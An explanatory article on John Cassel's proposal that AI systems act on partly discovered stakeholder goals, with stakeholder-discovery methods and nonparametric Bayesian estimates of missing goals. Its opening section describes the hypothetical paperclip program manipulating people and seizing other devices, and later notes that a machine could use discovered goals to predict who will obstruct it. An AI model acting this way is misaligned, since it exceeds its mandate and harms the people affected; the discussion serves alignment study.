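# Acting on partly discovered stakeholder goals: a design strategy for beneficial AI

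## What does it mean to act on partly discovered goals?

Acting on partly discovered goals is a strategy for designing AI systems when nobody can list everything that the people affected will want from them. The designers look for those people and their goals, estimate how much they have yet to find, and act once the mistakes that further inquiry would prevent no longer justify it. They keep looking while they act. John Cassel, a programmer and design researcher at the software company Wolfram Research, developed the idea for design in general in 2014 and applied it in 2017 to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The strategy rests on what he called the "nonparametric intuition", the view that no list of the relevant goals is ever complete but that sensible trade-offs can uncover part of what is missing.

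*The Methodological Unboundedness of Limited Discovery Processes* (Cassel, 2014) defines a stakeholder as anyone who has an interest in a design or may alter its outcome. An affected party is anyone who bears the effects, including those who cannot speak up (infants, animals, people not yet born). A goal is a property that a stakeholder wants the outcome to have. Cassel separates goals (targets) from constraints (limits), but the word "goal" can cover both, since somebody wants the limits too. His example of good goal-finding is health-care furniture that the firm Sittris designed to resist germs, clean easily, support very heavy patients, let air through and suit the bodies of the caregivers who work around it. A designer who starts from the word "chair" has perhaps one or two of these goals.

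An AI system usually pursues an objective that someone has specified precisely. The objective is incomplete if it omits something that affected parties care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, observe that the objectives people give to AI systems often specify only part of what the user wants. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of an autonomous car that may never turn at a busy intersection if safe driving is defined as always giving way. According to *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), objectives are incomplete because people weigh many goals against each other automatically, often without noticing, and so have a hard time writing them down.

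### The paperclip program

Cassel made his case about AI in *The Nonparametric Intuition*, a short essay posted on 6 April 2017 on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, an umbrella organisation for work on extreme risks. The essay starts from a thought experiment already familiar in writing about AI.

Suppose that an industrial program has the job of making as many paperclips as possible. It also has general intelligence, an internet connection and the ability to process text, so it can look for inventive ways to do the job. It need not limit itself to the wire and machines it started with. It may find that it can make more paperclips by manipulating people and taking control of other devices. In the worst case, it makes a great many paperclips and causes widespread destruction.

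"Make more paperclips" was a tolerable instruction for a program that could only adjust the machines in one factory. The instruction omitted nearly everything people care about, but this did little harm because the program could not affect those things. It became dangerous when the program could affect more of the world but the instruction stayed the same. Much of Cassel's proposal follows from this mismatch between an unchanged instruction and a more capable program.

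### Better goals, or learned goals

Cassel says the common response is to specify goals more carefully. AI developers do a good deal of this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes their detailed specifications for how a model should behave, which guide the technical teams and data annotators who train and evaluate it. Cassel doubts that any such list would work. A program that pursues it "with mechanical single-mindedness" will probably find a loophole or a paradox, and become either as narrowly destructive as the paperclip maker or self-defeating. The car stuck at the intersection is a mild case of self-defeat. Cassel doesn't prove this claim, but observes that a list without loopholes is difficult to write.

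*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) also argues that nobody can expect the people who specify a system's rewards to get them right, "especially not in one go". But careful specification in practice is less naive than Cassel's sketch of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that existing frameworks often place objective-setting early in a project while also recommending continuous refinement. Still, a schedule for revising the list of objectives doesn't show how much is missing from it, or whether the system should hold back in the meantime.

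The other familiar remedy is to have the machine learn what people want. Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, thinks we can seldom specify objectives completely and correctly. He therefore proposes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out uncertain about them and uses human behaviour as evidence of what they are. The formal version is an assistance game. In the basic case, a robot has to maximise a payoff that only the person knows. The robot begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the payoffs the person might have, and updates it as the two interact.

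Cassel gives this remedy half a sentence. Cassel (2017), in *Limits to the Nonparametric Intuition*, a follow-up essay of 11 April, sets aside "a capacity to learn some set of goals" together with goals that someone formulates beforehand, and offers no argument. An argument is not hard to supply, though. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate payoff *g* after evidence *d* is

P(*g* | *d*) = P(*d* | *g*) × P(*g*) / P(*d*)

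so a payoff that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the robot sees. The robot can work out which of the payoffs in its prior is the right one. It cannot learn a payoff that its designers left out. That is the difference between uncertainty, where someone does not know how likely a possibility is, and unawareness, where the possibility has never occurred to them. Russell's own summary of the theory reflects it: the result that such a robot has non-negative value to humans holds under assumptions about the prior's "support", which is the set of payoffs that the prior does not rule out.

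This argument is not decisive, because a designer can choose a very broad prior, and researchers have extended assistance games to several people and to people who do not know their own preferences. Cassel's phrase "some set of goals" fits a narrow prior much better than a broad one. But someone still has to specify which people the game includes. Russell lists as an open problem how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. Cassel starts earlier, when nobody yet knows who those people are.

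### An open list

Cassel's own proposal is to tell the program that its list of goals is incomplete and to give it a way of working under that condition. He runs the steps together. Pulled apart, they go roughly like this:

1. The list stays open. The program has its initial goals and the capacity to add others, and it proceeds on the understanding that the list may never be complete.
2. The list has a scope. The initial goals belong with the resources, operations, consequences and stakeholders that the program had at the outset. They are appropriate to those and carry no authority beyond them.
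3. New means call for new ends. When the program finds a resource or a method from outside the initial set, it cannot simply apply the old goals to it. It first has to develop a richer understanding of what might matter there, and to whom.
4. The program gains that understanding through discovery activities: an interview, a prototype trial, a question to a user, or anything else that might reveal a new stakeholder or goal. As it goes, it forms an idea of how much these activities are still turning up. (Cassel borrows the reasoning from nonparametric Bayesian statistics, in which the number of categories is itself something to infer from the data.)
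5. The program acts when more discovery would cost more than the expected harm it would prevent. Cassel calls this point the cost/risk equilibrium, and the attitude that goes with it "a modest confidence".

He does not apply these steps to the paperclip program, but it is easy to do. Suppose the program starts with one factory, one wire supplier and a short list of goals: output, cost and staff safety. It then finds that it could buy the rails of a disused branch line and melt them down. The purchase does well on output and cost, but that is not enough to justify it, because the program was given those goals along with its initial resources, which did not include rails. So the program asks who else has an interest in the rails. It learns from the railway company that some volunteers hope to reopen the line, and from the town council that the old sleepers leach creosote when workers lift them.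 Its next several inquiries turn up nothing new, and another month of them would cost more than any harm it could reasonably expect to prevent. It therefore buys one small lot, from a siding that nobody wants, and watches what happens.

That last purchase is both an action and a discovery activity. Cassel expects this to be normal, because a trial, a pilot, or a reversible or inconsequential experiment gathers information while it serves the goals already on the list. At the equilibrium, the program starts to learn more from the results of acting than from asking around beforehand, so "stop inquiring and act" describes it a little too crudely. The program's confidence is modest because any action might still conflict with a goal it has not found, which Cassel considers a reason for moderation in general.

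Many people have doubted that anyone could write a complete list of human goals. Cassel's more distinctive claim is that a searcher can learn something useful about the missing goals from how quickly new ones have been appearing and what each one took to find. He argues that many engineering frameworks make an "epistemological error" by judging a solution on the information its designers gathered and ignoring the rate at which that information arrived. For example, two teams might each have a list of twelve goals, but one has heard nothing new in its last nine interviews, while the other added three goals yesterday. A framework based only on the lists would rate the teams equally, even though the second is plainly not ready to build.

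### Paralysis and runaway search

Cassel foresaw two ways the program could fail. It might not act at all, either because it found contradictory goals that no action could satisfy together, or because it waited until no undiscovered goals remained, which would never happen. Or it might pursue goal discovery as single-mindedly as it had pursued making paperclips, consuming resources to find out what everybody wants.

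His answer to both problems is that the program has to weigh the resources an inquiry would use against its expected benefit. If every inquiry uses some resources, and the expected benefit falls as new goals become rarer, then at some point another inquiry is not worth making. A program that reasons this way will stop searching and act, rather than wait or search for ever.

This depends heavily on which losses are counted against the search. Cassel's 2014 paper counts the "time, goodwill, material resources" that design activities use up, which the project can then no longer spend on the design itself. For a very capable program with enormous resources, these losses might be trivial, and it could then search on a ruinous scale while following the rule exactly. To prevent that, the count has to include the harm that the search does to other people, some of whom the program will not have discovered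 yet. Its incomplete knowledge therefore also affects the estimate of losses, which Cassel relies on to contain the problem of incompleteness. This may matter less for small inquiries that use few resources, where nobody stands to lose much, than for the large ones that a superintelligence could carry out.

The equilibrium also doesn't help a program that froze because its goals conflict. It determines when to stop looking, but not whose goal should give way.

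### Where the proposal comes from

Cassel opens the essay by admitting that he had followed neither the popular nor the academic discussion of superintelligence, and he offers "uninformed thoughts" from his experience in another field. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page, *John Benjamin Cassel, M.Des., B.Sc*, he has a degree in computer science from the University of Illinois and a master's in strategic foresight and innovation from OCAD University in Toronto. One of the research questions listed there is how people can know when their understanding of the causes at work is "complete enough". On his profile at Wolfram's community site, Cassel says he is a research programmer who works on the scientific content of Wolfram|Alpha, the company's question-answering service, with a focus on biology.

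In a 2012 post for the same blog, Cassel argued that even a very simplified comparison of risks is computationally hard, because people must take many precautions in full or not at all. Suppose a budget can remove 80 units of harm, and the risks are 50, 40 and 35 units. Removing the largest first leaves too little for either of the others, while removing the two smaller ones would eliminate 75 units. With many risks, no known method finds the best combination quickly in every case. Cassel concluded that nobody should expect individuals, organisations or governments to compare risks accurately for themselves, and he asked for design methods that "aim to broadly discover information". The 2014 paper supplies such a method. But the cost/risk equilibrium also requires someone to weigh a partly unknown risk, so the difficulty he described in 2012 is one more reason to keep confidence modest.

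Cassel's paper came out on 19 December 2014 in *Relating Systems Thinking and Design II*, a special issue of the Norwegian-hosted journal *FORMakademisk*. He defines terms, proposes a large set of measures for judging how well a design process has explored its problem, and lists future work, including using the measures to score case studies of past projects. He reports no experiment and no worked case of his own. In an editorial with the same title as the special issue, Peter Jones (2014) calls the approach "effective" for open-ended problems that require discovery, but he points to no trial of it, and he taught at the university where Cassel had done the underlying research.

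The proposal seems to have had little follow-up. Web searches by title, author and year, DOI and characteristic phrases found no work that tests, criticises or cites it, although a full citation index might list something they missed. The closest work is a later paper on choosing participants for design workshops, *Evolutionary Stakeholder Discovery* (Jones, 2018). It describes "non-parametric design contexts", in which a team may not know a field well enough even to identify the relevant stakeholders, but its reference list does not include Cassel. The proposal has therefore not faced serious criticism, and any support for it must come from research on its parts: how designers search, how statisticians estimate what a search has missed, and how machines learn what people want.

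### A rule for designers or a disposition in the machine

That support will not apply equally to the 2017 essay's two proposals, which are a rule for people who design AI and a disposition for them to build into the AI. Cassel starts by wanting to tell the program that its list of goals is incomplete, so that the program has to search for the rest. He then describes how human designers search and criticises the frameworks that engineers use. By the end, he is writing about the AI again, arguing that a superintelligence should avoid the engineers' mistake. A team could follow the design rule scrupulously and still ship a system with a fixed but well-researched objective, and a careless team might conceivably build a system that asks good questions.

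The rule resembles advice that designers already get. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) urges designers of agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) to write down who the stakeholders are, what each wants and whom the system should benefit most. Once the system is running, they should ask stakeholders for feedback and check whether the assumptions behind the design were correct. Cassel would also ask how quickly the team was still finding new stakeholders when it stopped looking.

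*Scalar reward is not enough* gives a small example of the disposition. A parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The AI system correctly identifies it as an animal, but has never had to choose between animal safety, human safety, damage to products and production. It may then try to reach a responsible human and, if that fails, shut down safely. Interviews before launch would probably not have identified the parrot as an affected party, so the system has to deal with it on the spot. However diligent the designers are, the system will need some behaviour of this kind.

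Designers' experience is decent evidence for the rule but much weaker evidence for the disposition. Designers share a social world with the people they interview, and Cassel himself says that experienced designers can tell when a stakeholder is holding back. Designers also usually have too little power to do great damage before someone objects, whereas a superintelligence that stopped its search too early might not be able to correct the mistake.

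A further gap, which looks more serious, is that a machine can discover a goal without adopting it. A designer who learns that nurses hurt their backs on a chair will normally take that as a reason to change the chair. If the paperclip program learns that volunteers want their railway back, it can use that fact mainly to predict who will get in the way, unless it already gives weight to what affected parties want. Cassel writes of adding goals to the list as though finding a goal and adopting it were one step. For human designers they nearly are, but a machine needs some basis for adopting the goals it finds, and Cassel does not supply one. One candidate is Russell's first principle, that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. If that is the basis, the open list needs something from the approach that Cassel set aside in half a sentence.

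## How do designers find stakeholders and goals missing from the brief?

Human designers usually adopt the goals they find, so the hard part for them is finding those goals. A client writes the brief before anyone has studied the problem closely, and it typically names a few goals and some intended users. Designers call this early stage the "fuzzy front end". Cassel bases his advice for superintelligence on designers' habits for getting through this stage.

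In Cassel's example of hospital furniture, a team that only asked patients about comfort could easily miss germ resistance, which matters most to the next patient, and caregiver ergonomics, which matters to nurses who bend over the chair all day but don't sit in it. Cassel took the example from the manufacturer's brochure, which is reasonable evidence that hospitals want these properties but doesn't show how the firm discovered them. To see how a small team might discover them, suppose its brief is for "a comfortable chair for hospital wards".

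### From a thin brief to a longer list

The team would begin with cheap exercises and a variety of people: a walk round the ward with a cleaner, ten minutes with a porter, a sketch on the staff-room table. At this stage it doesn't yet know which questions are worth an expensive study. Cassel proposes a measure of how well an early activity saves later work:

effectiveness = 1 − (cost of the activities undertaken / cost of the later activities they make unnecessary)

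If the team spends half a day with the cleaner, learns that disinfectant ruins the fabric they had in mind, and so avoids a ten-day trial of it, the score is 1 − 0.5/10 = 0.95. A twelve-day comfort study that saves only four days of later work scores −2. Cassel warns that scores can be negative when a team does work too early and later findings undermine the results. He also warns that a quick approximation can eliminate good designs by mistake. For example, the team might give up on fabric altogether when a coated one would have survived.

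Designers can do some early discovery without interviews. Each branch of design has loose guidelines about which stakeholders and concerns to expect, and Cassel suggests that a team either develop each generic goal or explicitly rule it out. His list includes manufacturability, total cost of ownership, ecological impact and compliance with regulations. Going through it takes an afternoon, but it can only reveal goals that someone has encountered before.

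When the team talks to people, it should ask why. Cassel gives the example of a newcomer looking for the best restaurant in town. A name answers the question, but the reasons for choosing that restaurant (good value, friendly service, close ties with local food suppliers) are criteria that can each guide a new inquiry. On the ward, a nurse might say she prefers the old chair to the new one. If the team asks why, she might explain that its arm drops down, so a patient can slide across to the bed without being lifted. The team would then know that moving patients without lifting them is a goal, whereas a preference survey would probably have recorded only a vote for the old chair.

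Adept designers also switch quickly between candidate solutions and the effects those solutions would have. If a team sketches a chair on wheels, for example, porters could move it easily, but a patient who leans on it while standing up might fall, so it needs brakes. Someone has to remember to apply the brakes, and someone else has to clean hair out of the wheels. The rough sketch has revealed several goals and two people to talk to that weren't in the brief. Most of the useful work in this example is modifying the specifications. Cassel quotes and disputes an older engineering view that a design must satisfy a predefined set of specifications, even if designer and client sometimes modify them along the way.

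Drawing on Nigel Cross's research into design expertise, Cassel writes that novices sometimes freeze in analysis, whereas practising designers move quickly to possible solutions and occasionally become fixated on one. The best designers develop several ideas at once. This helps them find goals as well as solutions, because designers who consider only a wheeled chair will notice only the issues that wheeled chairs affect. Considering a large fixed recliner would have led the design team to ask about floor space and whether a resuscitation team could get past it.

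Designers advise continuing slightly beyond the point where ideas seem to run out. Cassel describes using a first brainstorming session to bring out all the "obvious ideas" before beginning a deeper analysis. The reasoning seems to be that people in the same room share many of the same ideas, so when they fall silent, they may have exhausted only those. If so, a longer meeting would probably help less than a different activity, such as spending a night shift on the ward. Cassel does not say how far "slightly" is, and designers need some estimate of what they have not yet found before they can decide when to stop.

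A quiet interview may also mean that somebody is holding back and needs prompting. Cassel says experienced designers notice this and know when to move an equivocating stakeholder on, but he doesn't explain how. In the chair project, a nurse might not mention her bad back while the ward manager is listening, so the team could speak to her alone, or ask what usually goes wrong for new colleagues. Prompting can plant the goal that the interviewer then "discovers". One rough check is whether the person adds details that weren't in the question. For example, "Yes, backs are a problem" is weak evidence compared with "It's worst on the left side of bay four, because the sink is in the way".

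Prototypes, experiential exercises and pilot runs come in between all of this. Designers use them mainly to see whether an intervention behaves as their analysis suggested, but they also uncover goals that people cannot state in the abstract. Ryan (2014), in *A Framework for Systemic Design*, which appeared in the same journal issue as Cassel's paper, follows the design theorist Donald Schön in treating an experimental action as exploration, a test of a move and a test of a hypothesis all at once. If the team puts two trial chairs on a ward, it can see whatever happens, check whether nurses lift less, and find out whether the dropping arm is the reason. (A small pilot also limits the damage if the design is bad, but that is a separate argument for it.)

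Ryan says there are more efficient approaches than this one when stakeholders share the same values, the important variables are measurable, and old solutions still work. For example, a hospital that likes its current chairs and needs forty more should probably just order them.

### Asking stakeholders who is missing

Most of these habits assume that the team already has the right people to talk to. If nobody has thought of the laundry staff, even skilled interviews with nurses may not bring up the laundry staff's concerns. The usual remedy is snowball sampling, in which the team makes a preliminary list of stakeholders, asks them who should be added, then asks the new people the same question, and so on. The University of Twente's *Snowball Sampling with Stakeholders* recommends it because people already involved are good sources on who is missing. It also notes that the technique is non-random,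 so the team can't treat the resulting list as representative of everyone affected.

Soo Ling Lim and Anthony Finkelstein, software engineers at University College London, turned the idea into a full method for large software projects. Lim and Finkelstein (2012), in *StakeRare*, use referrals to find the people and then ratings to find and rank what those people need. The method works as follows:

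1. Stakeholders recommend other stakeholders and stakeholder roles.
2. The analysts build a social network in which each stakeholder is a node and each recommendation is a link.
3. They use measures of position in the network to estimate how much influence each person has on the project.
4. The stakeholders rate an initial list of requirements (the software engineer's word for what a system must do or satisfy).
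5. Collaborative filtering, the technique by which online shops suggest products that similar customers liked, recommends further requirements to each person.
6. The analysts rank the requirements by their ratings, weighted by the influence of the people who gave them.

Lim and Finkelstein tried StakeRare on a software project for a system with 30,000 users, surveying and interviewing 87 stakeholders. They report that it predicted stakeholders' needs accurately and produced a more complete and more accurately ranked list of requirements than the project's existing method, in a fraction of the time.

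The project was RALIC, at University College London. According to the software-engineering blog The Shape of Code, the researchers started with 22 names and 28 roles, and after four rounds of snowball sampling they had 61 responses containing 127 names and 70 roles. The roles are probably the better measure of discovery, since the first person from a new department may raise many more new concerns than a fifth person from the security office. If the original roles are all among the 70, the researchers gained about two new roles for every three responses, which seems very good for a short question. The referrals also uncovered a critical role that the project had overlooked, an omission that had significantly affected the project's success.

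These totals don't show whether the fourth round was still producing new roles as fast as the first, which Cassel would want to know. The test also covered only one project at one university, and the method's inventors ran it. "More complete" means more complete than the project's own list. With 87 participants and 30,000 users, both lists could easily have missed some needs.

The researchers also made a closed list of 50 possible stakeholders from the project's documentation, mixed in the names of other university staff as noise, and had the people on it mark those they considered stakeholders. Recognising a name is easier than thinking of one, and the decoys presumably showed how readily people would call anybody a stakeholder. But people can't mark a name that isn't on the list. The open question produced 127 names, more than twice as many as the whole closed list contained, decoys included,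 although some of those people may have had little real interest in the system.

Snowballing is also limited to people whom a chain of referrals from the starting list can reach. If the ward manager names the nurses, the nurses name the porters, and the porters name only the nurses, more rounds will not reach the contractor who washes the covers off-site. A team can partly guard against this by starting from several unconnected places, such as a patients' charity and a cleaning firm as well as the ward manager, and checking whether the chains meet.

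StakeRare's ranking can give a low priority to a goal discovered through referrals. Take a simple weighted sum, with ratings from 0 to 5. Two managers, each with an influence of 0.4, give matching upholstery a 3, for a total of 2.4. A cleaner with an influence of 0.05 gives "no seams that trap dirt" a 5, for a total of 0.25. Her goal scores roughly a tenth as much as theirs, even though she cares more about it. Knowing who has influence can help a team avoid obstruction, but influence is a poor measure of how much someone stands to suffer, and affected parties who can't speak up may receive no recommendations at all. A cautious team would keep the full list of goals, unweighted, and use influence only to decide whom to consult about what.

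### Jones's search for empty places

Peter Jones's evolutionary stakeholder sampling starts with a map of the kinds of people who ought to be present and looks for those who are missing, rather than following referrals outward. Jones thinks ordinary sampling of users works well enough for products and services, and reserves his method for organisations and public policy, where a decision binds many groups. An AI system that decides which patients a hospital's nurses should see first seems to qualify.

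Jones argues fairly persuasively against the easier ways of filling a workshop. People who volunteer often have a personal interest in the outcome, which the organisers can't easily detect or balance. A random sample neglects people who are deeply informed about the issue, even though it looks fair. It can also miss small groups. If a group makes up 1% of those affected, a random sample of 50 people will include none of its members about 60% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50 is roughly 0.6). Inviting a bigger crowd, on the principle of "getting the whole system in the room", adds people without ensuring that they bring different perspectives. Jones therefore prefers purposive sampling, in which the organisers choose people because they match some part of a theory of the problem.

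That theory takes the form of a matrix with three dimensions. The first covers areas of expertise, using the STEEP categories from forecasting (social, technological, economic, environmental and political). The second covers worldviews, based on the philosopher Bruno Latour's "modes of existence", which distinguish, for example, legal, scientific and religious ways of establishing what is true. The third covers social variety, such as age, gender, culture and experience. The matrix draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's principle of requisite variety, roughly that a controller needs as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it handles. In Jones's view, a group that makes decisions for a social system needs a range of perspectives that matches the system's variety.

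Suppose the hospital's planning group has twelve names for its workshop on the AI system. When the planners place the names on the matrix, they see that seven are clinicians or engineers with a scientific outlook and that nobody represents a religious one, so they invite the chaplain. She points out that a system that sends nurses to patients whose condition is changing fastest may leave dying patients alone for hours, because their condition is now unlikely to change much. Nobody had listed "no one should die alone" as a goal. The planners had been asking how nurses could reach the sickest patients first. They might now ask which patients can safely wait and which should not be made to wait.

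Jones expects that kind of revision. The organisers frame the issue, analyse the stakeholder categories and recruit people who fit them. They then reframe the question around what those people care about, which may call for different people. This "evolutionary" process needs several passes. He argues that the choice of participants may matter more for a lasting consensus than the choice of workshop method, because each person included displaces another and the resulting group will define the problem.

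Jones argues from experience. He developed the model from foresight studies in Canada and two action-research cases with a large US government laboratory. In action research, researchers study a process while taking part in it. His working paper doesn't compare the goals a group found using the matrix with those a similar group found without it. It is easier to accept his more modest claim that the matrix is, at minimum, a checklist that exposes possible blind spots among the people available.

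Even as a checklist, the matrix can only reveal gaps under the headings it already has. If it has no heading for people outside the hospital, it will have no empty cell to show that the neighbours who hear the ambulances are missing. Ryan observes that the maps designers draw reveal "at least as much about our own frameworks and biases" as about the situation. Jones himself asks how anyone could know that a group has enough variety without first modelling the social system in detail, and the planners need help from the system's members to build that model. Jones's preference for committed participants also leaves people out. He wants people with a continuing stake and the ability to act on what the group decides, which makes sense if the decision has to last but would probably exclude a patient who is in hospital for only a few days.

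Referral and Jones's matrix make up for some of each other's weaknesses. An empty cell in the matrix can suggest where to start a new chain of referrals, and a referral to someone who fits none of the headings is a sign that the matrix is missing a heading.

### Language models as readers and interviewers

Many organisations can't consult everyone in a large market, so they rely on documents or representatives. Software can now process far more of this indirect evidence than a team of analysts could. In *Mining App Reviews for User Feedback Analysis in Requirements Engineering*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues describe work at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya on extracting information from mobile app reviews. These reviews can show which features people use, how satisfied they are and what problems are emerging. Remaining difficulties include identifying which features a review refers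 to, interpreting ambiguous sentiment and getting automated methods to work at scale.

A review that reads "Great, now it tells my whole family when I leave the house" could be praise for a location-sharing feature or a sarcastic complaint about privacy. If it is a complaint and the software classifies it as praise, the team misses a goal that was there in the text. Better language models should help with this, but they can't do much about who writes reviews. Most reviewers are people who installed the app, and a teenager whose parents installed it to follow him may never post a review.

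A language model can also conduct the interview with thousands of people in parallel, asking each an opening question, following up on the answer and asking why. On Cassel's account this should improve designs, because designers who can discover more for the same cost will have discovered more by the time they stop. If an interview by a person costs a project £200 and one by a model costs £2, a budget of £4,000 buys 2,000 interviews instead of 20.

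The saving is smaller than it looks, because only the interviewer has become cheaper. At half an hour each, those 2,000 interviews still take 1,000 hours of respondents' time and use up some of their goodwill. The additional interviews may also reach more of the same kinds of people, those who are online, have time and don't mind talking to a machine. After interviewing 200 office workers, a project would probably learn more by sending a human interviewer to five night cleaners.

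It is harder to predict how well a model would do at the craft part, noticing that someone is holding back. Some people might admit to software what they would hide from their manager's consultant, but others might reasonably assume that their manager will read the transcript. A fair comparison would randomly assign willing people from the same groups to a model or a human interviewer, give both the same time, and have analysts judge the transcripts without knowing who asked the questions. The analysts would count only goals that led to a change in the design, since Cassel locates the value of a discovery in such changes. Counting all the goals would favour whichever interviewer got people to talk the most.

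### Can a simulated stakeholder reveal a goal?

With even less effort, a team can consult a model instead of people. It can ask the model to list everyone a system might affect and the harms each might suffer, or to play a ward nurse in an interview. Such a list tends to look thorough whether or not it is, so the team needs a way to check it.

Cassel's "Objective Look-ahead Effectiveness" can be used to score a model's proposed goals, although he proposed the measure years before this use was possible. It is the degree to which goals that designers assess before consulting stakeholders turn out to be goals that stakeholders establish. If a model proposes 40 goals for the hospital's AI system, and interviews with staff and patients confirm 10 of them, the score is 25%. That score doesn't show much about what the model missed, so the team should also record which goals came up only in the interviews.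 If there were 6 of those, the model's list included 10 of the 16 goals that people held, or about 63%. The interviews should take place before staff see the model's list. Otherwise staff may simply agree with it, as people do with plausible lists, and the model will appear to have missed nothing. Adding some deliberately irrelevant goals to the list, like the decoy names in the RALIC study, would help to show how much of the agreement is meaningful.

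The simulated nurse raises a more basic problem. Call the real nurses' goals *G*, everything that went into the model through its training and the team's instructions *M*, and the simulated nurse's answers *A*. The real goals can affect the answers only by way of *M*. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(*G*; *A*) ≤ I(*G*; *M*)

where I(*G*; *A*) is the amount of information that the answers carry about the goals. However many times the team runs the interview, the answers cannot contain more information about these nurses than the model's training and instructions already did. If the sink in bay four is in the way, and nobody has ever written this down where the model could read it, the simulated nurse has no means of reporting it. She may well complain about a sink, since sinks are often in the way, but the team will not know whether hers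 exists.

The exercise can still help, because a goal only has to be missing from the team's own list to count as undiscovered. A model trained on a vast amount of text about hospitals can produce many details that a team of chair designers doesn't know. Drop-down arms, pressure sores and the weight limits of hoists could all come up in the first simulated interview, leaving the team better prepared for the first real one. The model serves as a good reference library that can also suggest what to look up. The team should then check each answer with people on the ward.

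Treating simulated interviews as a sample of stakeholders is risky. After thirty of them, the team will probably hear little that is new because the model has begun to repeat itself, but this looks the same as having found nearly everything. A team that pooled these interviews with real ones would see its discovery rate fall and might stop too early. It should count the two kinds separately and use only the interviews with real people to judge how much remains to be found.

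## How can designers estimate how many goals they have not found?

Designers can estimate how likely the next report is to contain a goal nobody has mentioned, although they can't count the goals still missing. They base this estimate on how many different goals people have named so far and how often each has come up. Cassel's essay for the Lifeboat Foundation explains the reasoning with the example of a newcomer who asks residents for the best restaurant in town. The first answer is always new, but later answers repeat more and more often, and the share of residents naming each restaurant stabilises. The newcomer soon stops hearing new names if most of the town loves the same three places, but keeps hearing them for a long time if tastes vary widely.

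### The Chinese restaurant process

Cassel assumes that the answers are exchangeable, meaning that any sequence of answers has the same probability as the same answers in a different order. This is roughly true if a newcomer stops people at random, but not if the newcomer asks a chef, then the chef's brother, then the brother's friends, because answers that come close together will tend to resemble each other.

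Cassel gives no formulas, but he cites the probabilists David Aldous and Jim Pitman, who both wrote about the Chinese restaurant process, a standard model of exchangeable answers. In this model, customers enter an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables, one at a time. Each customer either joins an occupied table, with probability proportional to the number of people already sitting there, or starts a new one, with probability proportional to a fixed number *a*, the concentration parameter.

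For a design team, each customer is a report and each table is a goal. Suppose that everyone the hospital-chair team talks to names the one thing that matters most to them. After *n* reports, of which *m* named a particular goal,

P(the next report names a new goal) = *a* / (*a* + *n*)

P(the next report names that particular goal) = *m* / (*a* + *n*)

The first formula gives the discovery rate. It equals 1 for the first report, when *n* is 0, and falls from there.

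The order of the reports doesn't affect their combined probability. For example, if *a* = 2 and the reports are lifting, lifting, cleaning, the first is certain to be new, the second repeats it with probability 1/3, and the third is new with probability 2/4, so the combined probability is 1/6. If the order is lifting, cleaning, lifting, the probabilities are 1, 2/3 and 1/4, and their product is also 1/6.

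### Twenty reports and a dry spell

Two hospitals might differ a great deal in how varied their staff's concerns are. Adding up the chance of a new goal at each report gives the number of goals that a team should expect to have found:

| | *a* = 2 | *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals found after 20 reports, on average | 5.3 | 11.3 |
| Chance that report 21 names a new goal | 9% | 33% |
| Chance that reports 21 to 30 name nothing new | 45% | 3% |
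| Goals found after 200 reports, on average | 9.8 | 30.9 |

In both hospitals, the chance of finding a new goal shrinks but never reaches zero. This is a formal version of Cassel's claim that no list of goals is ever complete. But an incomplete list can still be nearly good enough. At the hospital where *a* is 2, another 180 reports after the first 20 would reveal only four or five more goals.

Now suppose the next ten people after the first 20 name only goals the team already has. If *a* is 2, this happens almost half the time, so a team that believed *a* was 2 learns little from it. If *a* is 10, it happens about once in 30 projects, so a team that believed *a* was 10 has strong evidence that it was wrong. If the team thought the two values were equally likely after 20 reports, the odds become about 14 to 1 in favour of 2, and its estimate of the chance that the next report names a new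 goal falls from 21% to 7%.

Cassel says instead that a dry spell might just be bad luck, and that the newcomer who knows how dispersed the answers are may do well to keep asking. He is right if the newcomer knows this from a source other than the answers themselves. In the Chinese restaurant process, the chance of a new goal depends only on *a* and the number of reports, so a dry spell matters only because it can change the team's estimate of *a*. If *a* is 10, the chance after 30 reports is still 25%, even if the last ten were all repeats.

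Cassel's 2014 paper uses the word "concentration" in two opposite senses. When he introduces the term, a larger concentration means more categories and a longer search, but when he discusses trade-offs, more concentration means "a shorter path to diminishing returns". The second sense is closer to ordinary English, in which opinion is concentrated if everybody likes the same restaurant. He also proposes a measure called Objective Concentration, the chance that an activity reveals a new goal. This is a discovery rate, and it falls as the team works, whereas *a* in these formulas stays the same.

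### When each person reports several goals

Most people have more than one thing to say about a chair. For this case Cassel cites a model by Thomas Griffiths and Zoubin Ghahramani, the Indian buffet process, in which each customer takes several dishes instead of sitting at one table. Applied to goals, it works like this:

1. The first person names some number of goals, *a* on average.
2. Person number *n* considers each goal already on the list and names it with probability *m*/*n*, where *m* is the number of earlier people who named it.
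3. The same person then adds some new goals, *a*/*n* on average. (The number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent rare events.)

After *n* people, the expected length of the list is *a* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*), where *a* is the average number of goals each person names. If *a* is six, the team should have about 18 goals after 10 people, 22 after 20 and 26 after 40. The 21st person has a 25% chance of adding at least one new goal.

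The simple version uses *a* to set both how much each person says and how fast new goals appear. That is awkward if the staff are talkative but all have the same complaints. Thibaux and Jordan, whom Cassel also cites, have a version with a second parameter that separates the two.

Cassel proposes using one process for the kinds of stakeholder that turn up and the other for the goals each kind reports, and measuring the two rates separately. I think this is more useful in practice than he acknowledges, because the rates call for different work. If new goals come mostly from new kinds of people, the team should look for more kinds. If they come mostly from more people of a kind already found, such as nurses, the team should probably talk to more nurses, or to the same ones for longer.

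### Counting the goals heard once

Both processes need a value for *a*, but the Good–Turing estimate does not. To estimate the chance that the next report will name a new goal, the team divides the number of goals that came up in exactly one report by the number of reports. If 40 people each name one goal and six goals come up only once, that chance is about 6/40, or 15%.

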